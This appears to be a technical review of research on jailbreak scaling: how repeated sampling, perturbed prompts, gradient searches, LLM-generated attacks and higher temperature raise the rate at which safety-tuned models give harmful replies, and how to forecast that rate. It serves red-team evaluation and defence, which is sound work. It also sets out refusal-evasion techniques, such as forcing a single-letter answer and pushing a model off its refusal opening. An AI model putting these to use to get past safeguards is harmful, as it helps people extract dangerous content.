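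Averaging over different wordings can explain the steeper curve. Angell and colleagues found that even ordinary rewording, with no attempt to mislead the model, can change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Suppose a request has p = 0.00001 in its original wording, but one in a hundred altered copies has p = 0.1. A randomly chosen copy then succeeds with probability of at least 0.001, so the request takes about 1,000 attempts with altered copies instead of about 100,000 with the original wording. Far fewer requests then have p near zero.

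The successful copies do not jailbreak a model reliably. When Hughes and colleagues sent them again, at T = 1, to the six closed models they had tested with text, between 15% and 46% of the new replies were harmful, depending on the model. Success still depended on which reply the model happened to sample, as well as on the copy.

Feng and colleagues also tested two attacks in which a specially trained language model writes a new prompt for each attempt. After 1,000 attempts, one had succeeded on 98.7% of requests according to the HarmBench classifier and 92.7% according to GPT-4.1-mini. The other's success rate rose quickly, reaching 94.4% after 20 attempts, 96.4% after 50 and 99.3% after 1,000, according to GPT-4.1-mini. This may be partly because its developers had trained it on HarmBench and against Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the target model.

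### Saturation and the differences between models

When success rates level off early, extra attempts add little. With the strongest attack on Llama 3.1 8B, at least one of the first 20 attempts succeeded for 94.4% of the requests, and the next 980 attempts added only five percentage points. Early saturation also hides differences between models. Under genetic search, Beyer and colleagues found a ten-point gap in success rate between Gemma and Llama with one reply and no gap with 50. Reporting only ASR@50 would therefore make the two models look equally weak.

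A low success rate with few samples is weak evidence that the rate has a limit. Beyer and colleagues tested the same released version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers as Hughes and colleagues. None of Beyer and colleagues' five attacks exceeded a 13% success rate with 50 replies. When they repeated requests unchanged, the rate rose from 4% at 100 replies to 9% at 1,000 and was still rising. Hughes and colleagues reached 52% with 10,000 perturbed copies. The defence made the success rate rise much more slowly, which matters to anyone limited to a small number of samples, but none of these experiments found a level at which it stopped rising.

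The success rate against the deeply aligned Llama 2 7B varies more with the type of attack. With 50 replies per request, three of the five attacks succeeded on between 4% and 12% of requests, while the two gradient searches, which use the model's own parameters, reached 37% and 54%. The model's training to recover from a compliant opening seems to protect it against most ways of altering a prompt, but much less against gradient searches, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run.

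The same requests tend to be hard to jailbreak on most models. Hughes and colleagues ranked the 159 HarmBench requests by how many perturbed copies each needed before its first success, and compared the rankings between models. For most pairs, the rank correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8. Runs with different random seeds on one closed model gave correlations of 0.78 and 0.86, so rankings from different models were nearly as similar as repeated rankings from the same model. The model with circuit breakers was an exception, with correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5 with the others. Circuit breakers appear to block a partly different set of requests, as well as blocking requests more effectively.

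Model size alone does not explain the differences. In Angell and colleagues' test, Llama 3.2 1B was by far the weakest model and the larger Llama 3.1 8B did better, but Olmo 3 7B was the strongest of the five, ahead of Phi-4, which has about twice as many parameters. On Beyer and colleagues' unchanged requests, Gemma 3 1B was more robust than Llama 3.1 8B, a model roughly eight times its size. The developers' safety training also differs in all these comparisons, so its effect cannot be separated from that of size.

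Phi-4, at 14 billion parameters, is the largest open-weight target in any of these experiments. Beyer and colleagues tested only models below 10 billion parameters because of limited resources, and they list larger models and other model families as future work. Olmo 3, from late 2025, is the most recent model with a measured curve. For two other recent models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, Larsen drew only five replies per request at each temperature. That is enough to find requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with, but far too few to measure the kind of success rates that emerged on the older models only after hundreds or thousands of attempts.

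## What happens at very large budgets, and whether small tests predict it

With 400 requests, making 100 attempts at each takes 40,000 replies, and making 10,000 attempts at each takes four million. Evaluators would therefore like to measure the failure curve up to about N = 100 and calculate the rest. But the rest of the curve depends on requests that have not yet succeeded, and a small test provides little information about them. After a hundred failures in a row, a request's p is probably below about 0.03, but it could be 0.01 or 0.00001. Any forecast therefore depends on an assumption about how common such small values are.

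Three papers from 2026 make different assumptions, which are easier to compare on the logarithmic scale E = −ln p. Biroli calls E a request's barrier. A request with p = 0.01 has a barrier of 4.6, and each further tenfold fall in p adds 2.3.

- Feng and colleagues assume that p follows a Beta distribution. The share of requests with a barrier above E then falls roughly as e^(−αE), so there are always harder requests to come, and the failure curve approaches a power law.
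- Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, allow for a highest barrier that no request exceeds. The failure curve then ends in an exponential fall.
- Biroli assumes that barriers are roughly normally distributed. Very high barriers exist but are much rarer than under a Beta distribution, so the failure curve eventually falls faster than any power law without becoming exponential.

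The difference can be measured with the local exponent, which is the exponent of the power law that has the same slope as the failure curve at a given N. At large N, the local exponent settles at α under the Beta law, grows in proportion to N if there is a highest barrier, and grows roughly with the logarithm of N if barriers are normally distributed.

### Forecasting with the Beta law

Feng and colleagues forecast ASR@N in three steps:

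1. Make n attempts at each request and count the successes, k.
2. Find the α and β that make the observed counts most probable.
3. Take ASR@n from the data and extend it to N with the fitted α.

The second step uses the Beta-binomial distribution. If p follows a Beta distribution, the probability of k successes in n attempts at a randomly chosen request is

P(k) = C(n, k) · B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

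where B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). A computer multiplies these probabilities over all the requests and searches for the α and β that give the largest product. A simpler method would treat k/n as the true p of each request, but a request with no successes in 100 attempts would then have p = 0. The Beta-binomial fit allows for bad luck, since it expects some requests to fail every time even though none of them has p = 0.

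The formula for the third step is

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

Under a power law, going from n to N attempts multiplies the failure rate by (n/N)^α. If ASR@100 is 80% and α is 0.5, the failure rate falls from 20% at 100 attempts to about 6.3% at 1,000, so ASR rises to about 93.7%. Starting from the measured failure rate removes β from the formula and corrects for part of any mismatch between the data and the Beta distribution.

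Feng and colleagues tested the method on their 159 HarmBench requests, with 10,000 attempts at each. They forecast ASR@1,000 from 100 randomly drawn attempts at each request and compared it with the value from the full data. They repeated this five times for every combination of three attacks, two target models and two judges. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. A baseline that put k/n into the single-request formula was off by 12.04 points, mainly because it assumes that a request with no success in those 100 attempts will never succeed. The paper's introduction gives the error as 1.25 points, but the twelve errors in its results table average 1.66, so 1.25 may be left over from an earlier draft.

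The method did slightly better on Llama 3.1 8B, the only open-weight target, with an average error of about 1.2 points. For perturbed copies of the requests, it forecast a success rate of 96.4% by the HarmBench classifier (97.6% measured) and 88.9% by GPT-4.1-mini (88.0% measured). Across all the combinations, more data reduced the average error, from 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request to 1.3 with 200. With 100 attempts at only 40 requests, the error was 2.9 points.

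The formula can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a target success rate. From 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues estimated that perturbed copies would reach 95% on Llama after 466 attempts, and the true figure was 484. For an attack in which a language model writes the prompts, they estimated 382, and the true figure was 320. Their accompanying explanation of α is backwards. It associates a small α with rapidly growing risk, but in their formula a small α means slower gains from more attempts.

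These forecasts of the success rate are good, but errors in percentage points look small when nearly every request has succeeded. In one test on GPT-4.1-mini, the forecast was 99.71% and the measured rate 99.97%. The error is only 0.26 points, but the forecast failure rate of 0.29% is almost ten times the measured 0.03%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, a bias that Feng and colleagues list as an open problem. A failure rate that falls faster than a power law would produce this bias. The simplified formula does not explain it, because the exact Beta curve falls slightly more slowly from the same starting point and would give even lower forecasts.

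The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the twelve cases, was borderline in one and failed in two, both on Llama. A pass is weak support, because the 159 requests include only a few of the very hard ones that matter most at large N. Feng and colleagues released the method as a Python package that gives a confidence interval with each forecast. In the paper, the interval for the formula above accounts for uncertainty in α, but not for the possibility that p follows a distribution other than the Beta.

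They also describe a variant in which some requests can never succeed, so the failure curve levels off above zero. A small test cannot easily detect this, because a request with p = 0.0001 will usually fail all of 100 attempts, just as one with p = 0 would.

### A lowest possible p

Halder and colleagues consider the opposite possibility, that even the safest request has some chance of a harmful reply. Suppose that p is never below a minimum, p_min, and let ε be the fraction by which a request's chance of a safe reply falls short of the highest possible value, 1 − p_min. If the share of requests within a small distance ε of that value is c·ε^ν, their theorem gives, for large N,

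1 − ASR@N ≈ c · Γ(ν + 1) · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN), where μ = −ln(1 − p_min)

When p_min is small, μ is almost equal to it.

The proof adds one step to the earlier power-law calculation. The chance that N attempts all fail, (1 − p)^N, is the product of (1 − p_min)^N and [(1 − p)/(1 − p_min)]^N. The first factor is the same for every request and equals e^(−μN). The second depends on how far the request's p is above p_min, and averaging it over the requests gives a power law in N. If p_min is zero, the exponential factor disappears and the result is Schaeffer and colleagues' theorem. Schaeffer and colleagues had already worked out one example with a minimum, in which the density of p is proportional to 1/p between a lower limit a and an upper limit. The failure curve is then proportional to (1 − a)^N / N, which is Halder and colleagues' formula with ν = 1.

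The exponential factor has little visible effect until N approaches 1/p_min. With p_min = 0.001, the factor is 0.90 at N = 100, 0.37 at N = 1,000 and 0.00005 at N = 10,000. Results from a test that stops at 100 attempts would closely follow a power law and show little sign of the exponential decline at larger N.

Halder and colleagues sampled instruction-tuned Llama and OLMo models on AdvBench and other request sets, with Mistral 7B as the judge. They compared plain requests with requests that included attack text found by a gradient search or another automated search. For plain requests, the failure curve was close to a power law. With attack text, it could fall much faster, and they needed the exponential factor to describe it. According to the theorem, the faster fall comes from a change at the safest end of the distribution of p, and a gradient search did change that end on Llama 3.2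 3B.

The curve for a stronger closed model, which the researchers call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law even under attack. They conclude that the curve's shape depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

They also propose a mechanism, using a simplified model from the physics of disordered magnets. Each reply is a string of binary symbols, and the most probable strings form clusters. They label some clusters unsafe, and attack text shifts probability towards these. If the shift is weak, some requests still have almost no probability in unsafe clusters, so p can be arbitrarily close to zero. If the shift is strong, every request has some probability there, so p has a minimum above zero. A strong attack could therefore produce a minimum, but the model is too simple to predict its size for a real language model.

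A minimum can also come from judging errors. A judge that wrongly labels a fixed share of refusals as harmful gives every request at least that chance of an apparent success.

### Normally distributed barriers

Biroli's model compares a harmful reply to a particle crossing a barrier between a safe and an unsafe region. Each request has a barrier of its own, and each perturbed copy adds a random amount that also depends on the temperature. When an experimenter draws only one reply to each copy, the failure curve depends only on the average p over copies, so one effective barrier per request is enough. With (1 − p)^N approximated by e^(−Np), the curve is

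1 − ASR@N ≈ average over requests of exp(−N · e^(−E))

where E is approximately normal with mean m and standard deviation σ. The fitted values show why the spread matters. For Gemma 2 9B they are m = 3.03 and σ = 0.69, and for Llama 3.1 8B they are 2.75 and 1.89. The typical request has a similar p on both models, about 5% and 6%. After 100 attempts, however, the formula leaves about 4% of requests without a success on Gemma and 14% on Llama. Llama's wider spread gives it more requests that succeed almost immediately and more that hold out for a long time.

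Biroli adjusted the strength of the perturbation separately for each model, aiming for a typical per-attempt probability of 1% to 5%, so this comparison does not rank the models by safety. In most of the experiments, the perturbation was random noise added to the vectors that represent the request's tokens inside the model, which requires access to the weights. A smaller experiment on one model altered the letters of the request instead.

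The five models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and one, the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, had no safety training. Biroli tested the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 3B and 7B most thoroughly, on 400 AdvBench requests each. To fit the forecasting model, Biroli drew 300 replies to each of 100 perturbed copies per request, then checked the forecasts in a separate run with one reply to each of 10,000 copies. The other three models had 100 requests each and no such run, so the evidence on very large budgets comes only from the two instruction-tuned Qwen models.

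On Qwen2.5 3B, the local exponent rose from 0.1 at N = 2 to above 2 at N between 100 and 1,000. Biroli says this directly contradicts the power law, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Every account predicts a low exponent at the start, because when few requests have succeeded, the local exponent is close to N times the average p, which is about 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 here. At the upper end, the hardest few of the 400 requests strongly influence the curve.

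The results for Qwen2.5 7B are more informative, because no single request accounted for more than half of the remaining failures until N passed 5,000. The table gives the local exponent under Biroli's main judge (Granite Guardian) and under the stricter HarmBench classifier. The last row comes from the normal-barrier model, fitted to the HarmBench labels.

| Attempts (N) | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
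|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, Granite Guardian | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Measured, HarmBench classifier | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Normal-barrier model, HarmBench labels | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

Each roughly threefold increase in N adds between 0.11 and 0.16 to the measured exponent. Under the Beta law, the exponent also rises at first but should soon level off. With β = 16, as in one of Feng and colleagues' fits for Llama, the exponent reaches 95% of its final value by N = 300. The measured exponents, however, rose by another 41% and 76% between N = 300 and N = 3,000.

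Halder and colleagues' formula does not fit this range well either. Its local exponent is ν + μN, so the exponent should rise almost 30 times as much from 1,000 to 3,000 attempts as from 30 to 100, but the measured rises are about equal. This does not refute their theorem, which applies only at large N and allows μ to be zero when an attack is weak. But if μ is zero, the exponent should settle at a constant, and it did not do so over this range.

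The normal-barrier model fits the HarmBench labels closely but Granite Guardian's labels less well. With Granite Guardian's labels, the fitted mean and spread imply an exponent above 1 at N = 3,000, but the measured exponent was 0.89. The true curve for those labels seems to lie between the Beta law and the normal-barrier model.

### The hardest request in a finite test set

Any claim about an exponential phase has to allow for the hardest request in the test set, which determines the final stage of the curve. For M requests, that stage is (1 − p_min)^N / M, which is exactly Halder and colleagues' formula with ν = 0 and c = 1/M. The curve for any finite test set in which every request can succeed must therefore end in an exponential fall, even if the wider population of possible requests has no minimum p.

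Biroli argues from three pieces of evidence that this effect explains the exponential phase. The first comes from Qwen2.5 3B with Granite Guardian's labels. At least 90 of the 10,000 attempts succeeded on every one of the 400 requests, so the hardest request had a success probability per attempt, p_min, of about 0.009. The failure curve followed the normal-barrier model until N reached about 110, which is 1/p_min, and then became exponential. The local exponent rose to about 100, as expected, because it is close to N × p_min when one request dominates.

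When the HarmBench classifier labeled the same replies, five requests had no success in 10,000 attempts and the exponential phase did not appear. In the fitted model, that phase starts at about 20,000 attempts. Because the replies were identical, the change from a power-like curve to an exponential one depended on the judge. A human check makes the Granite Guardian result look even weaker, because almost all of the "successes" on the hardest requests were judging errors.

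Biroli also calculated the failure curve for random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset followed the common curve until its own hardest request dominated the result. Larger subsets followed it for longer, as expected if the departure from the curve is a finite-set effect.

The same reasoning applies to Llama 3 8B. Schaeffer and colleagues attributed its unusually fast-falling curve to a lack of hard requests, which leaves open why those requests were missing. There may be no request that Llama 3 8B refuses almost every time, as Halder and colleagues' account would allow, or 159 requests may have been too few to include one.

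Halder and colleagues' results fit both explanations. Attack text raises the p of the hardest requests, so it could create a true minimum, but it could also make the hardest request in the test set dominate the curve at a smaller number of samples. Either effect would bend the curve under attack and leave it nearly straight without one. A closed model that resists the attack would also show a power law in both cases. Biroli used a different kind of attack, did not reanalyse Halder and colleagues' data, and claims only that the exponential phase is consistent with a finite-set effect.

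### Which forecast was closest

Biroli compared three forecasts with the separate run of up to 10,000 attempts: the normal-barrier model, Feng and colleagues' Beta law, and a straight line drawn through the first 100 points of the curve on logarithmic axes. The table gives each forecast's average error in the base-10 logarithm of the failure rate. An error of 0.09 means the forecast failure rate was typically wrong by a factor of 1.2, and errors of 0.22 and 0.29 correspond to factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

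| Model and labels | Normal barriers | Beta law | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, Granite Guardian | 0.09 | 0.22 | 1.30 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench classifier | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, both judges agree | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Granite Guardian | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench classifier | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, both judges agree | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

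The normal-barrier model was the most accurate in every row. For someone who only wants the success rate, the advantage is smaller than it appears. If the true failure rate is 2%, overestimating it by a factor of 1.9 gives an ASR of 96.2% instead of 98%.

The first row is also weaker than the others. With Granite Guardian's labels on Qwen2.5 3B, the Beta law and the normal-barrier model were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. They differed in accuracy only after the failure rate had fallen below 0.1%, which is less than half of one request out of 400. On Qwen2.5 7B, they differed within a few hundred attempts, while many more requests still contributed to the curve.

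These forecasts used the same requests for fitting and testing. Biroli also fitted the models to a random half of the requests and forecast the failure curve of the other half, repeating this with 20 different splits. With the two stricter sets of labels, the errors were 0.02 to 0.07 for the normal-barrier model and 0.11 to 0.21 for the Beta law. With Granite Guardian's labels, the errors on Qwen2.5 7B were 0.10 and 0.23, respectively. On Qwen2.5 3B, they were 0.46 and 0.59, too large for either forecast to be useful. They were this large because one or two requests determined the end of each half's curve.

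In a test of 200 HarmBench requests on Qwen2.5 3B, Granite Guardian's labels gave a similar ranking of the methods, with errors of 0.11 for normal barriers, 0.19 for the Beta law and 0.78 for the straight line. Under the stricter labels, 86 or 135 of the requests never succeeded in 1,950 attempts, depending on the labels used, and all the methods were accurate to within 0.04. Too few requests succeeded under these labels for the data to distinguish the methods.

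The forecasts reached a hundred times beyond the largest N in the fit, but they used 30,000 replies per request (300 to each of 100 copies), three times as many as the run that checked them. Feng and colleagues used 100 replies per request and forecast only ten times further. Nobody has yet shown that 100 replies per request are enough for a reliable forecast at 10,000.

Biroli's results also show how much the fit depends on requests that never succeed during the fitting run. An earlier version dropped requests with fewer than three successes. Restoring them, with the constraint that their barriers must be high, cut the error on Qwen2.5 7B from 0.21 to 0.09 under Granite Guardian's labels. On Llama 3.1 8B, the earlier version had dropped 20 of the 100 requests, which made the typical request look twice as easy to jailbreak.

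### What larger request sets could settle

The three accounts are hard to tell apart with a few hundred requests. Suppose three failure curves all stand at 10% after 100 attempts, with a local exponent of 0.5. The first is a power law. The second has a minimum, μ = 0.0001. The third has a local exponent that rises by 0.25 with each tenfold increase in N, close to the rate measured on Qwen2.5 7B.

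| Attempts (N) | Power law | With a minimum p | Rising exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.39% | 0.32% |
| 100,000 | 0.32% | practically 0 | 0.024% |

After 10,000 attempts per request, the power law would leave about four of 400 requests without a success, and the other two curves would leave about two and one. Chance alone could account for those differences. With 10,000 requests, the numbers would be about 100, 39 and 32, which would clearly separate the power law from the other two curves. Separating those two from each other would take still more attempts.

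Adding requests would also test the competing explanations of the exponential phase, because they imply different shifts in where it starts. For Qwen2.5 3B with HarmBench labels, Biroli's fitted values imply that ten times as many requests would move the start from about 20,000 attempts to about 45,000. Under a Beta law with α = 0.5, the same increase would multiply the starting point by about 100, because the p of the hardest request falls as the inverse square of the number of requests. If p has a true minimum, the start should stop moving once it reaches about 1/p_min.

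The new requests would have to resemble the old ones. Using Granite Guardian's labels, Biroli found that the average barrier for each of HarmBench's six categories ranged from 2.6 to 3.8, which corresponds to a typical p of about 7% down to about 2%. A different mix of topics alone could therefore change the curve for a larger set.

### Spending more attempts on hard requests

An evaluator with a fixed number of attempts can also choose how to divide them among requests. Kazdan and colleagues make each new attempt at the request with the fewest successes so far. If several are tied, they choose the one with the fewest attempts, and break any remaining tie at random. Every request therefore gets one attempt first. Once a request succeeds, it gets no more attempts until all the others have succeeded once, so most attempts go to the requests that keep failing.

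The reasoning is that easy requests have little effect on the curve at large N. Whether p is 0.25 or 0.75, the request will almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts, and more data on it won't improve the forecast. For a simple estimator of the failure curve, Kazdan and colleagues show that the best number of attempts at a request is proportional to

√( p · (1 − p)^(2N − 1) )

This is largest when p = 1/(2N). The most useful requests for forecasting ASR@1,000 have p of about 0.0005, and a request with p = 0.01 needs almost no attempts. An evaluator doesn't know p in advance, so the rule uses the number of successes instead.

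The Beta-binomial fit can handle the unequal numbers of attempts because it can use a different n for each request. They would be a problem for a straight-line fit, which Kazdan and colleagues advise against anyway. The points on a failure curve all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The slope can also change along the curve. Suppose the failure rate is 0.9/N + 0.1/N^0.2. Between N = 1 and N = 10, the slope gives an exponent of about 0.8, and extending that line to N = 1,000 gives a failure rate of 0.4%. The true value is 2.6%, nearly all of it from the second term, which falls more slowly. The forecast in this example overestimates the attack's success, whereas the forecasts in Feng and colleagues' tests mostly underestimated it.

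Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on existing records of jailbreaks, mathematical problems and programming tasks, with 10,000 attempts at each item. They used a small part of each record to forecast success rates for up to 1,000 attempts. Their method, which combines targeted sampling with a Beta-binomial fit, was more accurate than a straight-line fit, which sometimes forecast success rates above 100%. It was also more accurate than the method Schaeffer and colleagues had used to estimate exponents. That method sorts the estimated values of p into bins, and its forecasts were too low at large N.

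Most of this improvement may come from the better fit. Kazdan and colleagues say they could not easily isolate the effect of targeted sampling in the real data, so they examined it in simulations. With 64 items whose p was spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 256 attempts in total, targeting cut the mean squared error by about two-thirds. It helped most when there were a few very hard items among many easy ones. When most items were hard, it made little or no difference, because nearly all of them stayed at zero successes and the rule split attempts almost equally among them.

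A well-defended model is likely to fall into that last group. For example, when Beyer and colleagues tried 100 unchanged requests 100 times each against circuit breakers, only 4 of the requests succeeded, so targeted sampling would have saved attempts on just those four.

It may then be better to use the budget for more requests than for more attempts at each one. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. This result assumes the Beta law is correct. Kazdan and colleagues prove that with more attempts at a fixed set of requests, their estimate approaches the best-fitting Beta distribution, which may still differ from the true distribution of p. If barriers are closer to normal, more sampling will make the forecast more precise but won't remove the error from assuming a Beta distribution.

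## How temperature changes the chance of a refusal

Each failure curve in the previous sections applies to only one temperature, because changing the temperature changes the per-attempt probability, p, for every request. The effect starts with the first token of the reply, where a higher temperature makes the sampler more likely to pick a token other than the most probable one.

### A choice between two opening tokens

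Suppose that a reply can begin in only two ways, with a token that leads to a refusal or a token that leads to a harmful answer, and that the refusal token's score is 4 units higher. By the softmax formula, the probability of compliance is

P(comply) = 1 / (1 + e^(4/T))

| Temperature | Odds of refusal against compliance | Probability of compliance | Average attempts until the first compliant reply |
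|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,981 to 1 | 0.03% | 2,982 |
| 1 | 55 to 1 | 1.8% | 56 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 11.9% | 8 |

With greedy decoding, the model always refuses in this case because the refusal token is the most likely one. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 makes compliance about 355 times as likely.

A lead of 4 units is realistic. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) measured how far typical refusal openings led typical compliant ones in five speech models built on safety-tuned text models. The average lead on harmful requests ranged from 3.0 to 13.1 units. In the two-token formula, a lead of 3.0 gives compliance a probability of 4.9% at T = 1 and 18.5% at T = 2, while a lead of 13.1 gives about 0.0002% and 0.14%. Doubling the temperature therefore multiplies the chance of compliance by about four in the first case and about 700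 in the second. The relative effect is greater when the lead is larger, although the chance of compliance remains far smaller.

### Why the opening matters so much

The two-token case assumes that the first token settles the whole reply. This is nearly true of real replies because refusals tend to start the same way. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found that 87 of the 91 refusals Qwen2.5 7B gave to harmful requests under greedy decoding began with "I'm sorry, but I". Foo and Lee found a similar pattern in a speech model from the Qwen2.5 family, where all 300 refusals began with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I".

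The first few tokens of a reply also influence whether the rest is harmful. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 330 harmful requests in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. The base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of them. When the researchers made its replies start with an apology and "I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. When they made safety-tuned models start with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the harmful share rose from near zero to more than 50%. They also compared the probabilities that the tuned and base models gave to each token of harmful answers, and found that safety training had changed the first few tokens much more than later ones. They conclude that random sampling can produce a harmful reply by drawing an opening other than the usual refusal.

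In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this concentration. Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text consistently, so even a base model is likely to continue a refusal once it has begun. Safety training raises the probability of each token in an example refusal, but it has less effect on tokens that already have a high probability. Most of the learning therefore happens at the start of the refusal. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, in both refusals and harmful answers. However, it levelled off at around 0.5, whereas their proof assumes a probability near 1, so the measurements support the explanation without confirming it.

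Replies that begin by complying and then refuse would weaken the link between opening and outcome, but Howard and colleagues found only 31 among 8,512 greedy refusals from seven models. It is more common for a compliant opening not to lead to a harmful answer. Foo and Lee suppressed an internal signal associated with refusal, which cut the refusal lead by 5.6 to 7.7 units in four of their models. In the two models where this was enough to cancel the average lead, 75% and 49% of refusals became harmful answers. In the other two, 10% and 0% did. The comparison is approximate because the leads and the cuts come from separate runs, but it is consistent with the first token strongly affecting the outcome without fully determining it.

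Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, asked Llama 3.1 8B open-ended versions of questions from a test of hazardous knowledge, ten times each at T = 0.7. The model refused some questions in some runs and answered them in others. In the original multiple-choice format, which requires a single-letter reply, it almost never refused, even on questions it usually refused in open form. A single letter leaves no room for the usual refusal opening, but the format also changes how the model processes the question.

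Developers can reduce this dependence on the opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares how likely a safety-tuned model and its untuned version are to produce each token of an unsafe reply. A staged training method raised the average difference in log-probability at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0, so the safety-tuned model went from about 27 times less likely to produce these tokens to about 8,100 times less likely. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a design in which the model first assesses the request and then writes a decision that controls the rest of the reply. Qi and colleagues found that the kind of training given to the deeply aligned Llama 2 7B made a model more robust to changes in decoding settings.

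*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that, in models that write out their reasoning before replying, the internal state at the first reasoning token predicts well whether the final reply will be a refusal. This holds even though these models sample many more tokens before the answer begins, which could give chance a larger role. In the seven non-reasoning set-ups that Howard and colleagues tested, the prediction was possible even earlier. A simple classifier using the model's state at the end of the prompt could tell a request that the model would refuse under greedy decoding from one that it would not, ranking such pairs correctly more than 99% of the time. The tendency to refuse is therefore present before the first token is sampled, and temperature affects how reliably the reply follows it.

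### Leaving the usual refusal without complying

Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5 7B refused 91 requests with a known refusal phrase. At temperature 2, 57% of its replies to these requests began with the same four tokens as the greedy reply, 19% began with a different recognisable refusal, and 24% did not match any known refusal opening.

Howard and colleagues also examined features inside the model, which are patterns of activity that a separate tool extracts. One late-layer feature associated with refusal was active at 48.7% of the first four token positions at T = 1 and 41.4% at T = 2. For comparison, they chose features unrelated to refusal that were active about equally often, and these hardly changed. Among the T = 2 replies, the refusal feature was active at 56% of positions when the reply kept the greedy opening and 26% when it refused with different wording.

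Temperature can weaken the refusal feature only by changing which words are sampled, because the model's internal state is the same at any temperature if the tokens so far are the same. The feature may also partly track the wording of a refusal instead of the decision to refuse. Its weakening therefore does not show that temperature directly weakens the model's tendency to refuse.

Most replies that don't use the stock refusal phrase are still refusals. The table covers 10,190 replies at each temperature to harmful requests that Qwen2.5 7B refused under greedy decoding.

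| Type of reply | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a stock opening | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 32.2% | 45.2% |
| Coherent reply that does not refuse | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Incoherent or unclear | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Between T = 1 and T = 2, the share of responses without a stock refusal opening rose from 27.5% to 52.7%, but the share of coherent non-refusals rose by only two percentage points. A judge that checked only for stock openings would have reported that the success rate nearly doubled. The two-token example likewise exaggerates the effect of temperature because it leaves out other ways to refuse.

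### Incoherence and truncation

A harmful answer needs a compliant opening followed by many sensible tokens. Higher temperatures make a compliant opening more likely but make the tokens after it less likely to be sensible, so the success rate can rise and then fall as temperature increases.

To see how quickly this can happen, suppose the reply opens as in the two-token example and continues for 200 more tokens. At each of those 200 positions, one sensible token scores 20 units above each of 50,000 nonsensical ones. The reply succeeds only if it opens with compliance and contains no nonsensical tokens.

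| Temperature | Compliant opening | No nonsense in 200 tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% | practically 100% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 98% | 1.8% |
| 1.1 | 2.6% | 88% | 2.3% |
| 1.2 | 3.4% | 56% | 1.9% |
| 1.5 | 6.5% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The success rate peaks near T = 1.1 and then falls sharply, because a small chance of nonsense at each token builds up over a long reply. The exact peak depends on the invented scores and the length of the reply. If truncation removed all 50,000 nonsensical tokens, the success rate would keep rising and reach 11.9% at T = 2.

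Howard and colleagues saw a similar collapse in Llama 3.1 8B. With top-p at 0.9 and no other truncation, 70.5% of its replies were degenerate at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2. As in the rainbow example, top-p let too many unlikely tokens through, so they switched Llama to p-less sampling, which adapts its cut-off to the distribution and kept the text coherent. They limited Qwen2.5 7B to the 20 most probable tokens as well as a top-p of 0.8, and it produced few incoherent replies even at T = 2 (see the previous table).

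Truncation can also block compliance at low temperatures. In the two-token example, refusal has a probability of 98.2% at T = 1. If the software applies temperature before top-p at 0.9, top-p keeps only the refusal token, so compliance is impossible. Compliance becomes possible only when refusal's probability drops below 90%, at a temperature of about 1.8, where p jumps from zero to 10%.

### A formula for moving between temperatures

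If temperature divided a request's whole barrier, −ln p, then p at a new temperature T' would simply be p(1)^(1/T'), where p(1) is its value at T = 1. Biroli argues that only part of the barrier changes. In his model, the chance that a reply to a given perturbed copy succeeds is

p(T) = exp(−α − η/T)

with a maximum of 1. Here α is the request's own part of the barrier and η is the part that the copy adds. Temperature divides only η. At T = 1, η equals −ln p(1) − α. Substituting this into the formula for a new temperature gives

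p(T') = exp[−α(1 − 1/T')] · p(1)^(1/T')

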